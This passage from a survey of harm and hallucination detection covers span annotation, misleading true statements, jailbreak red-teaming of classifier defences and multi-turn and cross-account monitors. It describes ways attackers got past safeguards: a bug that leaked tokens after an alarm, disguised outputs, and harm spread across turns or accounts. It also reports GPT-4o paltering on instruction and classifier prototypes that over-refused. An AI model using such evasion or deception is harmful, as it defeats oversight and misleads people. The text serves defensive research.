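One way to settle such cases is to ask which words would have to change. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mu-SHROOM competition, in which annotators marked the fewest characters that would need editing or deleting to make a model's answer correct. The organisers wrote questions about Wikipedia pages in 14 languages and chose answers that seemed to contain errors. At least three people marked each answer.

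Under this rule, the location of an error can depend on the question. For example, a model might write "Marie Curie discovered penicillin." The annotator should mark "Marie Curie" if the user asked who discovered penicillin, and "penicillin" if the user asked what Curie discovered.

The organisers measured agreement by taking every character that anyone had marked and averaging the share of annotators who marked it. On the test answers, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. With three annotators, the lowest possible score is 0.33, which occurs when they mark completely different characters. English had more annotators than most languages, which lowers the score, but the organisers found that this explained only part of the difference. They report "genuine disagreement" about where a hallucination begins and ends.

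*Enoki* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, argues that annotators often mark the whole phrase around an error instead of only the error. A detector that marks only the wrong word then scores lower because it is more precise than the labels.

People agree much better about whether a text contains a hallucination than about which words are hallucinated. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators judged whole answers from 17 models, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98. They had the correct answers and supporting evidence, which must have helped. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared an original text with an edited version and judged whether the edit had introduced a hallucination, and of what type. Their average kappa was 0.83. These figures are not on the same scale as the Mu-SHROOM scores, but the contrast makes sense, since two people can agree that Curie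 did not discover penicillin and still mark different words. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition to Mu-SHROOM that dropped the spans and asked only whether a text contains a hallucination.

The best Mu-SHROOM systems' overlap with the majority's marks ranged from 0.53 in Spanish to 0.78 in Italian, where 1 is a perfect match. An entry that retrieved outside documents had about a 70% chance of beating one that didn't. The organisers' trained classifier, which read the answers without checking facts, overlapped less with the human marks than a rule that marked every character. A false date usually looks just like a true one, so the text alone often doesn't contain enough evidence to tell them apart.

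More recent detectors still struggle to identify exactly which words are false. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-annotated datasets into a test of 6,461 examples, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. The highest F1 for marking the right words was 0.52. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.50 for words and 0.69 for sentences. The sentence score is higher partly because a sentence counts as false if any word in it is marked, so small errors in the boundaries don't affect it.

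The detector with the highest score was a version of Llama 2 trained on one of the six datasets. It scored 0.87 on that dataset's questions but only 0.37 on open questions from other datasets. What counts as a hallucinated word also varies between datasets. Annotators marked 3% of the words in one set of summaries and 47% in another, probably because both the instructions and the models differed.

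Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be the annotators' mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asked adjudicators to review summaries that human annotators and language models had labeled differently for hallucinations. The adjudicators mostly sided with the models. They also disagreed with one another, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

Errors should be easier to locate in mathematics, because a wrong step is wrong whatever the reader believes. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors to mark errors in maths solutions. The detectors' F1 scores were between 60 and 69 out of 100 against combined labels from GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5's marks scored only 84 to 88 against the labels it had helped to produce, so two strong models also disagreed noticeably about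 which tokens were wrong. The largest detector scored 41 to 49 on computer code, but at least 70 once its training included code.

### The first false token

Within a false span, the first token is much easier to detect than later ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers from four older models in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. At each token, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but it was barely better than guessing for later tokens.

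This is what one would expect if a model is uncertain when it starts an invented name but confident when it completes it. Once it has written the first half of an invented surname, it may be almost certain of the second half. The later tokens are just as false, but the model's uncertainty no longer reveals the error.

Snel and Oh compared the first false tokens with tokens from correct text in general, not with the first tokens of correct names. Any new name or number is hard to predict, so part of the effect may be unrelated to falsehood. The strongest signal can also come at the end of a marked span. Obeso and colleagues expect the final digits of "born in 2002" to be the most informative, because an annotator who marks the whole phrase starts the span two words before the error.

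### Checking claims one by one

Fact-checking systems often use a unit between the word and the whole answer. *FActScore* (2023), an influential early example, splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. It then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. If A is the set of atomic facts in an answer, the score is

number of facts in A that the source supports / number of facts in A.

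Splitting an answer into atomic facts handles errors that depend on two names, because a claim such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" is a single fact. But it loses the error's exact position. The system has to rewrite the answer as separate statements, and Obeso and colleagues point out that these no longer line up with the original tokens.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, all facts matter equally, and the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information. Treating all facts as equally important is a problem for measuring harm. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims. If nine are right and the tenth gives a dose ten times too high, the score is 90%. It would also be 90% if the only error were the year the medicine went on sale.

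Omissions don't lower the score. If an answer makes ten true claims and one is a warning about a dangerous interaction, deleting the warning changes the result from 10/10 to 9/9. An answer that recommends honey without the age limit could also get a perfect score. *FActScore* acknowledges that its metric measures only whether the stated facts are right, so a model can score higher by stating fewer of them.

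### What a true headline implies

Checking claims separately also misses what a reader infers from them together. In 2021, a Chicago Tribune headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the CDC was investigating why. All of this was accurate, but many readers would conclude that the vaccine had probably killed the doctor, which the headline does not state.

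The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature. It is something a speaker conveys without stating it, and listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to be informative and relevant. In this case, the reasoning might go as follows:

1. The newspaper chose to mention the vaccine in a headline about a death.
2. A newspaper would normally do that only if the vaccine had something to do with the death.
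3. The doctor was healthy, which makes other causes seem less likely.
4. So the vaccine probably caused the death.

If the headline had reported that the doctor died two weeks after buying a car, hardly anyone would blame the car. What readers infer therefore depends on their existing beliefs about cars and vaccines as well as on the words.

A writer can cancel an implicature, but not a statement, without contradiction. The newspaper could have added "but there is no sign that the vaccine was to blame" to its headline, but not to "The vaccine killed a healthy doctor". The cancelling words may come much later in the article, or not at all, so a detector given only the headline cannot determine whether the article will leave the reader with a false belief.

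A claim checker would break the headline into statements about the doctor's health, the vaccination, the death and the investigation, and find all of them true. To detect that the headline is misleading, it would first have to write out the implied claim, as annotators of implicit hate did with implied insults. It would also need information not in the headline, such as how many vaccinated people would have died in those two weeks anyway.

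### True events in a false order

The order of events can also imply something the text doesn't state, because readers tend to assume that a story tells events in the order they happened and that earlier events helped to cause later ones. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) used this to build MontageLie, a test in which true events are ordered to tell a false story.

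In their example, Mike is violent towards his partner Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, but the new order shifts some of the blame to Amy.

MontageLie has 1,303 cases, each with a book text or television transcript and a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split every summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story by adding one event at a time, treating each as if it came after the previous one. The degree of shuffling, D, is the fraction of event pairs in the wrong order. For example, if the original order is violence, break-up, outing, then moving the outing to the front reverses two of the three pairs, so D is 2/3. The hardest cases have a D of 0.05 to 0.15.

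Two annotators checked 200 of the misleading stories and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events unchanged.

Each detector received the source and had to score the correct summary above the misleading one. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Detector | What it checks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore*, using GPT-4o-mini | One atomic fact at a time | 0.50 |
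| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Individual facts and the order of events | 0.65 |

*FActScore* did no better than guessing, although the same language model did clearly better when given the whole text. A stronger model would not solve the problem, because even if *FActScore* checked every fact perfectly, it would give the true and the misleading story the same score, and its AUROC would still be 0.50.

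Reading the whole text has no such limit. The AUROC rose from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 0.63 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. All the models Zheng and colleagues tested are far behind the best current ones, so 0.64 should not count as a ceiling for judging a whole story.

DoveScore, their own method, keeps the separate facts but adds a check on the order of events. If every fact is true and a fraction α of the facts are events, its formula reduces to

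score = 1 − α × D.

The correct summary therefore scores 1 and every shuffled version scores less, so the method would separate them perfectly if it made no mistakes. But it relies on a language model to extract and sort the events. If 80% of the facts are events and D is 0.1, the misleading story should score 0.92, and a few sorting mistakes in the correct summary could easily erase the difference. DoveScore's AUROC on the hardest cases was only 0.58.

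A detector could not rely on comparing sentence order either. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the true summaries with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order on the page but not the order of events. The same sequence of sentences can be accurate or misleading depending on whether it includes a phrase such as "two years earlier".

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

These tests show that true statements can imply something false, but they don't measure how much such statements affect people. The best evidence on that comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates the difference with a false post about microchips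 in the vaccine and a factual article about a rare death after vaccination.

Allen and colleagues ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowd-worker ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links shared on Facebook, and combined these estimates with how often Facebook users had seen each link.

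A flagged post did more damage each time someone saw it. But the unflagged stories reached so many more people that Allen and colleagues put their total effect on vaccination intentions at 46 times that of the flagged posts. Roughly,

total effect = number of views × average effect per view.

Since the unflagged stories had a smaller effect per view but a total effect 46 times as large, they must have had more than 46 times as many views. For example, if a flagged story had twice the effect per view, the unflagged stories would need 92 times as many views.

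The Chicago Tribune story reached more than 50 million people, over 20% of Facebook's users in the United States. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged stories.

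The study separates two meanings of "harmful" that a single score for a text would merge. A moderator should look at flagged posts to find those most likely to mislead the next reader, but at the stories with the most views to reduce the total effect on vaccination. The number of views is not a property of the text, so no detector that reads only the text can estimate the total effect.

According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's persuasive effect per view was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. That is a judgement about the message of the whole story, and an accurate report of a death can score high on it, so the effect did not depend simply on truth.

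The figure of 46 is an indirect estimate. Allen and colleagues predicted the effects of most links from experiments on a smaller number, and those experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations. Some unflagged stories may also be false, because fact-checkers cannot review everything. Still, a moderate error in the estimated effect per view would be unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

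It is also debatable whether a newspaper does anything wrong by reporting a death that officials are investigating. The public has an interest in knowing about possible side effects, and removing such reports could also mislead people about the risks. A system that blocked every accurate story with a discouraging effect would also block legitimate safety warnings.

### Chatbots that use only true claims

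A language model can choose facts for their effect on a particular reader. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with people. It still promoted the theories effectively when they limited it to true claims. The paper calls this "paltering", the use of truthful statements to create a false impression, and warns that fact-checkers and automatic monitors may miss it because there is no false claim to flag.

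The conversations changed what people believed but had no comparable effect on what they were willing to share. GPT-4o was following instructions to mislead, so the experiment shows that a model can do this, not how often one does it unprompted. *JANUS* (2026) tests a related situation, in which a model has accurate facts and a goal that gives it a reason to distort them. It draws on research showing that emphasis, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can change how people interpret the same information.

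Selective answers are hard to detect because the evidence is partly in what the model left out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of misinformation in news, identifies eight common types of omission, such as leaving out background, comparisons or possible consequences. It compares articles with other news where possible, because what is missing is rarely clear from the article alone.

Finding an omission is not enough to show that a text is misleading. One of the eight types, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. Every short answer leaves out nearly everything that is true about its subject. A detector would also have to estimate whether the missing fact would have changed the reader's conclusion, which depends on the question and what the reader already knows.

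## Red-teaming and production use

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is a harder test than a fixed benchmark because attackers look for harm that the filter cannot recognise in the text it reads. If the harm were always in the words of the answer, a good enough filter on answers would stop every jailbreak, and reading the user's input as well would add nothing. Anthropic's results suggest that the input does matter, although they rest on very few successful attacks.

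### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues protected a model with one classifier for the user's input and a separate streaming classifier for the output. They invited 405 people to get past both, and about 183 actively participated. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate, partly from the participants' own reports, that the search took over 3,000 hours.

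None of the 113 submitted reports had answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A language model graded each answer by counting how many expected pieces of information it contained, so the measured harm builds up within an answer and then across all ten. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the grading rewarded sheer volume.

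By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six questions. Sharma and colleagues use this result to illustrate how an attacker would fare in a process with many steps. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence favors the defender, since a jailbreak that works for one step will often work for similar ones.

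The prototype that people attacked for 3,000 hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The paper's abstract reports a rise in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points, but this was for a later system with a different written policy, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues measured that rise, about 19 extra refusals, on 5,000 conversations. They tested the later system with automated attacks, so no system in the paper has both the low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

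On a sample of prompts from the campaign, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier caught some attacks that the input classifier missed. These figures don't show which classifier is more useful, because the reduction from the first one added includes attacks that both would have stopped.

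### An alarm followed by 128 more tokens

Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a fault in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. That is roughly 95 words of English, enough for several steps of a procedure.

How much a late stop helps depends on the kind of harm. Stopping an answer a sentence after a slur achieves almost nothing. If a set of instructions is stopped late, the user gets only part of the answer, but the parts can add up over many questions. This case shows that a classifier can recognise harm and still fail to prevent it. Sharma and colleagues don't say how much text the participants received before each alarm, so we can't tell from this case whether 128 tokens would have been enough by themselves.

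Tests of streaming detectors usually measure where the first alarm falls, but the user is also exposed to any text the software delivers between the alarm and the actual stop. Only a detector that forecasts harm before its onset has any margin for this delay. Cunningham and colleagues also report that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the whole system end to end.

### Answers that look harmless without the input

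In further tests of separate input and output classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks whose harmful answers looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the user's input. This resembles the honey example when only the parent's question gives the baby's age, but here the attacker separates the two parts on purpose. They also report that many disguised answers are still recognisable on their own, so the output classifier was of some use against such attacks.

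Disguising an answer can also make it worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that disguised the output and to 49% under another. A reader could decode both disguises without seeing the input, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy would be lost by hiding harm completely from an output classifier. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

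Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt, then checks the prompt together with the growing answer, in batches of tokens. They used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training.

They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight questions. The table shows the results for the two systems and their successors.

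| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 1 | About 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

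The rate of vulnerabilities roughly halved with the first exchange classifier, but the comparison rests on 15 events. If both systems had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have had a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's campaign. The expected number there would be 3.7, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

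A result this low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The calculation treats queries as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because participants tend to send many versions of the same idea.

Apart from context, the two systems differed in the model they guarded, which was Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem is that the old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from size. Greater strictness probably doesn't explain the exchange classifier's lower vulnerability rate, because it refused fewer production queries.

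The three systems with exchange classifiers together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as that of the separate classifiers, they would have had eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but weaker evidence of why, because Cunningham and colleagues also updated the classifiers, replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

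In the final system, a probe on the model's activations monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines both scores. In a month of tests on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. Because this estimate is based on a single event, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rate for the separate classifiers.

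### Evidence that builds up over a conversation

Attackers can also spread harm over separate requests, so that no single exchange contains all of it. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of conversation with two scores. One score, g, uses only the current turn, meaning one user message and its reply. The other, G, also uses the earlier turns. A conversation qualifies if it violates the policy as a whole and

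g(turn i) < τ for every i, while G(turn i, given the earlier turns) ≥ θ for at least one i,

where τ and θ are the thresholds for raising an alarm. The definition resembles that of compositional harm, with one important difference. It requires every turn to get a low score, which is weaker than requiring every turn to be harmless. A poor detector that misses an openly harmful message would therefore make more conversations qualify.

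Test data for gradually escalating conversations can contain a simple shortcut. In CoSafe, an existing collection, every escalating conversation has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counted turns would separate them perfectly. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a test in which every conversation has eight user turns and the harmful ones have harmless counterparts on the same topics.

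They also built a detector that tracks changes of topic, accumulated disclosures and growing compliance. On a rewritten version of their test, however, three general classifiers that read the whole transcript were almost perfect. A second test combined 750 attacks written by people with 222 ordinary conversations, all three turns long. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.919 there, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and a small full-response version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Access to the whole conversation seems to matter more than a special method for adding up risk. But the attacks and the ordinary conversations came from different collections, so the detectors may partly have recognised the source.

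The main argument for specialised detectors is that rereading a long conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. *DeepContext* (2026) updates a compact internal state at each turn instead of reprocessing earlier messages. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) summarises each turn as a list of numbers and returns to the detailed text only when necessary. It had an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-positive rate. Specialised training may explain part of that lead.

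Harm in a conversation can also have something like an onset. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector called TurnGate, which looks for the earliest turn at which the conversation as a whole completes a harmful capability. That turn need not contain the most dangerous information, because it may only add the last missing piece.

### Evidence from several accounts

A monitor limited to one conversation still misses harm that someone has divided between accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this problem and tested it on simulated cyberattacks. It works in three steps:

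1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score, using only that request and its own conversation.
2. Software groups the request with similar earlier ones, whichever account they came from.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

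The monitor adds up the highest scores in a group to determine when a review is needed. The language model that then makes the decision is given the requests together, so it can still detect harm that exists only in combination.

With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. Both monitors did worse with 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so some caught attacks had already made progress.

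Even a false positive rate of 1.47% would be high in production. In a stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. Real services probably have a far larger share of harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as that share grows. They used GPT-4.1 mini for the judgements, so a current model might do better.

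Red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months. It flagged their harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose only over the first few thousand tokens. The most useful additional evidence therefore came from outside the conversation, even for ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts under different accounts.

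### What other developers disclose

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect user prompts that request help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses in its Gemini products. Each training label covers a whole prompt, but the best probes score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens or its highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. This avoids diluting the signal by averaging, but the highest-scoring tokens aren't necessarily the harmful words.

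Kramár and colleagues also tested sending prompts that the probe could not classify confidently to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and the methods did little against attackers who adapted to them.

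OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filters at several levels. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. This keeps the user from seeing more text during the check but delays the answer.

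Another filter scans the messages in every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns one of these subjects, and a reasoning model then classifies the response and can block it. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account, such as repeated attempts to get prohibited help, and may restrict or ban the user. OpenAI says it does this because people can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

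How a request is judged can therefore depend on who sends it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and that the monitors use more context for those users. Two people could send identical prompts and get different answers, and a score based only on the words could not account for the difference.

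OpenAI also carries information about self-harm and violence towards others from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still failed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make the model overly cautious in a later, harmless conversation.

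How much evidence a monitor can combine also depends on how customers connect to the model. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions to detect when it acts outside its instructions. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so this monitor can check each one but cannot join them into a full record or automatically pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the agent without holding back each action, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes.

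## Filtering and training at the level of tokens

If harm lay in individual tokens, developers could easily remove it by blocking those tokens or training models not to write them. This works fairly well for insults. For many other harms, the most effective interventions either act on tokens that are harmless in themselves, such as the opening words of a refusal, or delete so much text that they remove a whole subject.

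### Word bans and steered generation

The simplest decoding filter sets the probability of every word on a list to zero. In 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested this kind of filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Models sometimes continued even innocuous openings with toxic text. Banning bad words reduced toxicity less than further training on non-toxic text did, and no method they tried was fully reliable.

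Later filters used additional models to judge each candidate token in context. GeDi, from 2020, and DExperts, from 2021, both compare how likely a token is in desirable and undesirable text. DExperts gets these probabilities from two extra models, one with training on non-toxic text and one with training on toxic text. If they give a token the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the filter multiplies the main model's probability by

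(p⁺ / p⁻)^α

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant α sets the strength of the filter. Suppose the main model has written "My neighbour is an" and is equally likely to continue with "idiot" or "engineer". The non-toxic model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.1 and the toxic model gives it 0.6, with the rest going to "engineer". With α = 1, the probability of "idiot" falls from 50% to about 7%.

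Both extra models take the prefix as input, so the filter can make "shoot" less likely in a threat without making it less likely in advice about photography.

In 2021, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reported that detoxifying models with such methods made them worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar loss that year for African American English and for text that mentions minorities. They traced it to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets, which can also cause identity-term bias in hate-speech detectors. When a steered model writes worse text about some people, the problem is harder to notice than a detector's false alarm.

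Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so the loss may be larger or smaller now. Still, any filter that learns toxicity from the same kind of data could make the same error.

### Editing the offending words afterwards

A filter that acts during generation cannot take later text into account. *LASER-EDIT* (Son, Eom and colleagues, 2026) instead edits a finished text. It trains a small energy model for each rule, such as "not toxic" or "does not contradict the premise", which gives low scores to texts that follow the rule. To find the words responsible for a violation, it calculates how sensitive the score is to small changes in each token's numerical representation, and marks the tokens with above-average sensitivity.

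In one version of the method, a language model rewrites the marked words. In the other, a second model proposes replacements or deletions, and the energy model ranks them. Either version can repeat until the text passes.

The toxicity test used 332 texts that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in response to non-toxic prompts. The energy model rated each text less than 95% likely to be acceptable, so many were probably only mildly offensive. The table compares the two versions with three alternatives. MuCoLa adjusts the tokens' numerical representations, and Mix&Match repeatedly resamples tokens throughout the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and was 5.24 for the original texts.

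| Method | Non-toxic results | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 96.1% | 0.143 | 5.07 | 1.27 |
| Mix&Match | 99.1% | 0.118 | 6.04 | 0.06 |
| Language model finds and rewrites the words | 100% | 0.137 | 5.29 | 12.35 |
| Energy model finds the words, language model rewrites them | 100% | 0.109 | 6.11 | 13.99 |
| Energy model finds and replaces them, language model smooths the text | 99.7% | 0.079 | 6.36 | 3.21 |

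At these speeds, a 100-token text takes about seven seconds with the fastest method and 28 minutes with Mix&Match. The methods with the lowest average toxicity also produced the least natural text, as measured by perplexity.

A language model given no information about where the toxicity was also made all of the texts non-toxic. The location was therefore hardly necessary, although providing it lowered the average toxicity slightly more than letting the model find the words itself. Perspective scored the toxicity, and in *HateCheck* it flagged nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement. A good Perspective score is thus better evidence that offensive wording has been removed than that hostile meaning has.

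Contradictions were harder to repair than toxicity. When correcting statements that contradicted a premise, the language model succeeded 94.2% of the time without being told which words to change, and 90.0% when the energy model marked them. The energy model may have marked the wrong words, since it found only two-thirds of the words that human-style labels identified as contradictory. The method also hides the marked words from the editor, which removes information about what the sentence meant.

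Son and colleagues then tried repairing sets of statements that could not all be true. In one collection, a repair usually meant changing a one-token answer to a question about a picture, and the energy model's own edits fixed 97.0% of the sets. In the other, a contradiction could involve more than two sentences, and the same method fixed 41.3%. The collections differ in other ways too, but we would expect this gap if editing works best when a single word can be wrong by itself. Even when given the correct locations in the easier collection, a language model fixed only 47.7% of the sets.

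The clearest comparison comes from 561 statements that were both toxic and contradictory. A language model without location hints removed the toxicity from 99% of them but the contradiction from only 67%. The energy model's edits raised the figure for contradiction to 89%. Because the same editor worked on the same statements for both problems, the toxicity seems to have been easier to edit out.

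### Repairing the model at one token

Editing a text leaves the model unchanged, so the same insult can return in the next answer. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, use the location of a toxic token to change the model's weights:

1. The model writes a continuation, and a toxicity classifier scores every prefix until one exceeds 0.1.
2. The method deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and selects the one whose deletion lowers the score most.
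3. It tries the model's 30 most likely tokens at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. It changes the weights so that the best acceptable token outranks the main toxic ones.
5. The model writes the text again, and the method cancels the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

Scanning prefixes avoids the problem that deletion has with two insults, because the scan stops at the first insult, before the second appears. Harm that comes from a combination of tokens remains a problem. In "Give a six-month-old a spoonful of honey", the last five tokens might be only "a spoonful of honey", so the method could not select the age. It would probably not select any tokens, because a toxicity classifier would not flag the sentence.

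Hsu and colleagues tested two ways of changing the weights of five models with up to three billion parameters. One edits the output layer, which turns activations into token scores, and the other edits layers in the middle of the model. On 1,886 prompts that mention gender or sex, average toxicity fell by between 70.5% and 93.7%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by between 0.1% and 20.4%.

Ordinary retraining of all the weights on the same few dozen prompts also reduced toxicity, but it raised perplexity at least fivefold in every model. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of editing, because the retraining had no limit on perplexity. When Hsu and colleagues added a limit for GPT-2, retraining reduced bias by 82.6% and raised perplexity by 22.9%. Their edits to the middle layers reduced bias by 94.1% and raised perplexity by 3.1%.

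On GPT-2, only nine of the 42 training prompts needed a repair and the output-layer version made just 16 edits, yet toxicity on the test prompts fell by 71%. The edits therefore affected much more than the sentences in which the method had found toxic tokens. Some of them may work like a soft ban, making a few words less likely in many similar contexts. That would be an easy way to reduce lexical harm, but like a ban, it would risk removing those words from harmless sentences too.

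The tests do not rule this out. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of the quality of text about the groups that the prompts mention, where the 2021 studies found the damage. The bias measure adds up how far each group's average toxicity is from the overall average, so a model that answered every prompt with the same bland sentence would get a perfect score.

### Training with a weight for each token

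Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of it, the training signal for an answer of n tokens is

R = γ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where rₜ is the logarithm of how much more probable token t has become since training began, and γ is a constant. Training increases R for the preferred answer minus R for the rejected one. Every token of the rejected answer counts equally, including harmless words such as "the".

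Li and colleagues tried giving each token of the rejected answer its own weight:

R = γ × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ).

The weight sₜ is the harm score from the paper's Streaming Content Monitor, whose training labels mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences. If harm is localized to particular tokens, the weighting should focus training on those tokens and leave the rest of the model's language unchanged.

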